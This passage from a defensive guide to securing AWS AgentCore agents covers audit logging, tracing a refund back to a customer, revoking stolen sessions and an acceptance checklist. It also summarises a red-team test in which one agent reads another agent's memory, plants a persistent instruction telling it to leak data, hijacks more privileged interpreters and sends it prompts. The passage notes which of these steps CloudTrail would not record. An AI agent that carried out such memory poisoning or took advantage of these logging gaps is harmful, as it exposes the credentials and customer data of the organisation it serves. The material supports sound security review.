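In June 2026, Mitigant tested what an attacker could do with the default role that Unit 42 had criticized. It set up two agents in the same account and gave the attacking agent the starter toolkit's wildcard role. The attack then followed four paths:

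| Target | What the attacking agent did |
|---|---|
| Container image | Downloaded the victim's image and found its memory ID in a file |
| Memory | Read the victim's conversations with one `ListEvents` request, then planted an instruction with `CreateEvent` |
| Code interpreters | Looked for an interpreter with a more powerful role and ran code in it |
| Runtime | Sent prompts to the victim, which acted on them with its own tools and permissions |

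The conversations included credentials for a production API and data used to verify customers' identities. The planted instruction persisted across sessions and told the victim to leak data in its later replies. The interpreter path gives an attacker new permissions only if the account has an interpreter with a more capable role.

The whole run took about four minutes. Most of that was setup, and the attack itself took less than one.

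By default, CloudTrail records management operations, such as listing agents and memory stores. It records data events, which are operations on the contents of those resources, only if the customer turns them on. Without data events, the log would have had no record of the memory theft, the planted instruction, the interpreter session or the prompts to the victim.

Even with data events turned on, the attack produced only a small share of the CloudTrail log entries, and CloudTrail replaced the planted text with `HIDDEN_DUE_TO_SECURITY_REASONS`. An investigator could see that one agent had written to another's memory, but would have to read the memory store to find out what it wrote.

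Mitigant built both agents and sells the software that ran the attack, so the test shows what the role allows but not how many companies are exposed. The shop can try the same four paths under its rewritten `SupportAgentRole`, and all should fail.

### Tracing one refund

Suppose customer 8120 gets a refund for order 4417 on AgentCore, and the payments team later wants to know who asked for it. With all the relevant logging on, the entries contain these identities:

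| Step | Identity in the log | Customer's ID |
|---|---|---|
| The chat application invokes the agent | The application's role | None |
| The agent calls the gateway | `SupportAgentRole` | None |
| The gateway calls `issue_refund` | `SupportGatewayRole` | None |
| The function updates the order | `IssueRefundRole` | None |
| The function assumes `PaymentsRefundRole` | In the support account, `IssueRefundRole`; in the payments account, the support account's number and an internal ID | `customer-8120`, as source identity |
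| The function pays the refund | `PaymentsRefundRole`, session `refund-4417` | `customer-8120`, as source identity |

The customer's ID is missing from the logs from the first step because the customer has no AWS identity. The ID appears again only when `issue_refund` sets it as the source identity, and even then the payment system's own log may contain only the session's name.

The payments team can work backwards from the refund, following a method that AWS described in 2016:

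1. Find the access key ID in the entry for the refund.
2. In the payments account, find the `AssumeRole` entry that issued this key. It contains the support account's number and a `sharedEventID`.
3. In the support account, find the `AssumeRole` entry with the same `sharedEventID`. It identifies `IssueRefundRole` as the caller.

The third step requires access to the support account's logs. If another company owned that account, the payments team would need its cooperation.

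The shop needs records of its own to trace the use of `IssueRefundRole` back to the conversation. `issue_refund` should log its request ID with the order number and the customer's ID. The gateway's CloudTrail entry has a `downstreamRequestIds` field for the requests the gateway made, according to AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events*. Matching those IDs to the function's log would connect the refund to one gateway call. The chat application should also log each customer's ID with the agent's session ID.

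CloudTrail hides the arguments of gateway calls, so the order number doesn't appear there. In Kanno's test, the gateway's application log did contain the arguments. The shop can use that log for investigations but should restrict who can read it.

A gateway that checks web tokens produces a different log entry. In AWS's example, the caller's account is `anonymous`, and the token's subject appears in a separate field. The subject identifies the customer only if the gateway received the customer's own token. If the agent used its own token, the subject identifies the agent.

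The design for the sales and finance departments has a similar weakness. AWS's sample code names every session `agent-user-session`, so the database entries for Leila and Tomas have the same role and session name. An investigator could still use the access key ID to find the request that exchanged the user's token for credentials, but putting the user's ID in the session name would be simpler.

### Actions under an interpreter's role

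CloudTrail identifies a caller by the credentials that signed the request, and code in an interpreter signs its requests with the credentials of the interpreter's role. If the support agent used its old interpreter to delete an invoice, the log entry would show the reporting role instead of `SupportAgentRole`. It would show the same role if a thief copied the credentials and deleted the invoice from another computer.

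To find out who submitted the code, an investigator needs the `InvokeCodeInterpreter` entry from around the same time. CloudTrail records that entry only if data events are turned on, and the entry identifies the caller but doesn't include the code. According to BeyondTrust, AgentCore automatically logs shell commands sent to a runtime, but a customer has to set up log delivery to record an interpreter's code. The interpreter logs also contain the code's output. In BeyondTrust's test, that output included the stolen credentials, so anyone who could read the log could have used them until they expired.

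Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* describes a rule for detecting such thefts. The rule raises an alert when an AgentCore role calls a service for the first time. Agents mostly call models, AgentCore itself and monitoring services, so a first call to AWS's secrets store is suspicious.

The rule matches roles whose names start with `AgentCore-` or contain `BedrockAgentCore`, so the shop would have to add `SupportAgentRole` and the reporting role. Even then, the rule could miss a thief who used the reporting role only to read files in storage, because that role normally reads files there.

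### Ending a stolen session

Suppose AWS issues credentials for a one-hour `PaymentsRefundRole` session at 10:00. A thief copies them, and the payments team discovers the theft at 10:10.

| Response at 10:10 | Stolen session | New sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove `IssueRefundRole` from the trust policy | Works until 11:00 | Blocked once the change has spread |
| Deny sessions issued before a cutoff | Stops working once the deny has spread | Allowed after the cutoff |
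| Both | Stops working once the deny has spread | Blocked once the change has spread |

AWS checks the trust policy only when someone requests a session, so changing it leaves the thief with another 50 minutes. It checks a session's permissions at every request, as AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains. A deny added to the role therefore also applies to sessions that already exist:

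```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": {
        "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-05T10:10:30Z"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The "Revoke active sessions" button in the IAM console attaches such a policy under the name `AWSRevokeOlderSessions`. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* states that the button sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future to include sessions issued while the change is spreading. Whoever presses it needs the `iam:PutRolePolicy` permission on the role.

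To confirm that the deny works, the team should make a harmless call, such as looking up a payment, with another session issued before the cutoff. `sts:GetCallerIdentity` is unsuitable for this check because it succeeds even when a policy denies it.

The deny also interrupts legitimate refunds in progress. `issue_refund` requests a new session for each refund, so it can work again after the cutoff, but an attacker who controls the function can also request a new session. In that case, the team should change the trust policy before revoking existing sessions, because otherwise the attacker could get a new one-hour session between the two steps. Revoking sessions again a few minutes later moves the cutoff forward and covers any session issued before the trust change had taken effect everywhere.

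The deny doesn't cover other roles that the thief has already assumed with the stolen credentials. The team should search the logs for `AssumeRole` requests made with the stolen access key and revoke those roles' sessions too.

If only one customer's session has leaked, the team could block it without interrupting other customers' refunds. AWS describes policies that revoke a single user's sessions. Here, a deny statement could match sessions whose `aws:SourceIdentity` is `customer-8120`. This would stop the leaked session, but an attacker who controlled `issue_refund` could get around it by choosing another customer's ID.

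If someone stole Leila's ID token, they could exchange it for new credentials after the cutoff, so her company would also have to block her ID in the shared role's trust policy until the token expired.

### Acceptance checklist

A reviewer can ask the shop for this evidence before accepting the agent:

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Each role works only for its intended agent or function | The trust policies and a list of who holds `iam:PassRole` for each role |
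| The agent can reach only the permissions it needs | The graph of roles, including functions, interpreters and sub-agents |
| The interpreter has no role, or someone has approved its role | The interpreter's settings and the approval |
| AWS blocks all six forbidden calls | The error or log entry for each, and a successful call with the wrong detail corrected |
| The gateway enforces the refund cap | The `ENFORCE` setting and log entries for amounts on both sides of the cap |
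| The logs include calls to agents, gateways, memory and interpreters | The CloudTrail settings and one recent data event of each type |
| The shop can trace a refund to a customer | A complete trace of one recent refund, prepared by someone who didn't build the agent |
| The shop can end a live session | The times of a practice revocation and of the first denied call |
| The tests cover the current version | The date of the last test and a list of changes since then |

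According to AWS, gateway data events are off by default, cost extra and never appear on CloudTrail's Event history page. A reviewer should therefore ask to see an entry from the stored log files.
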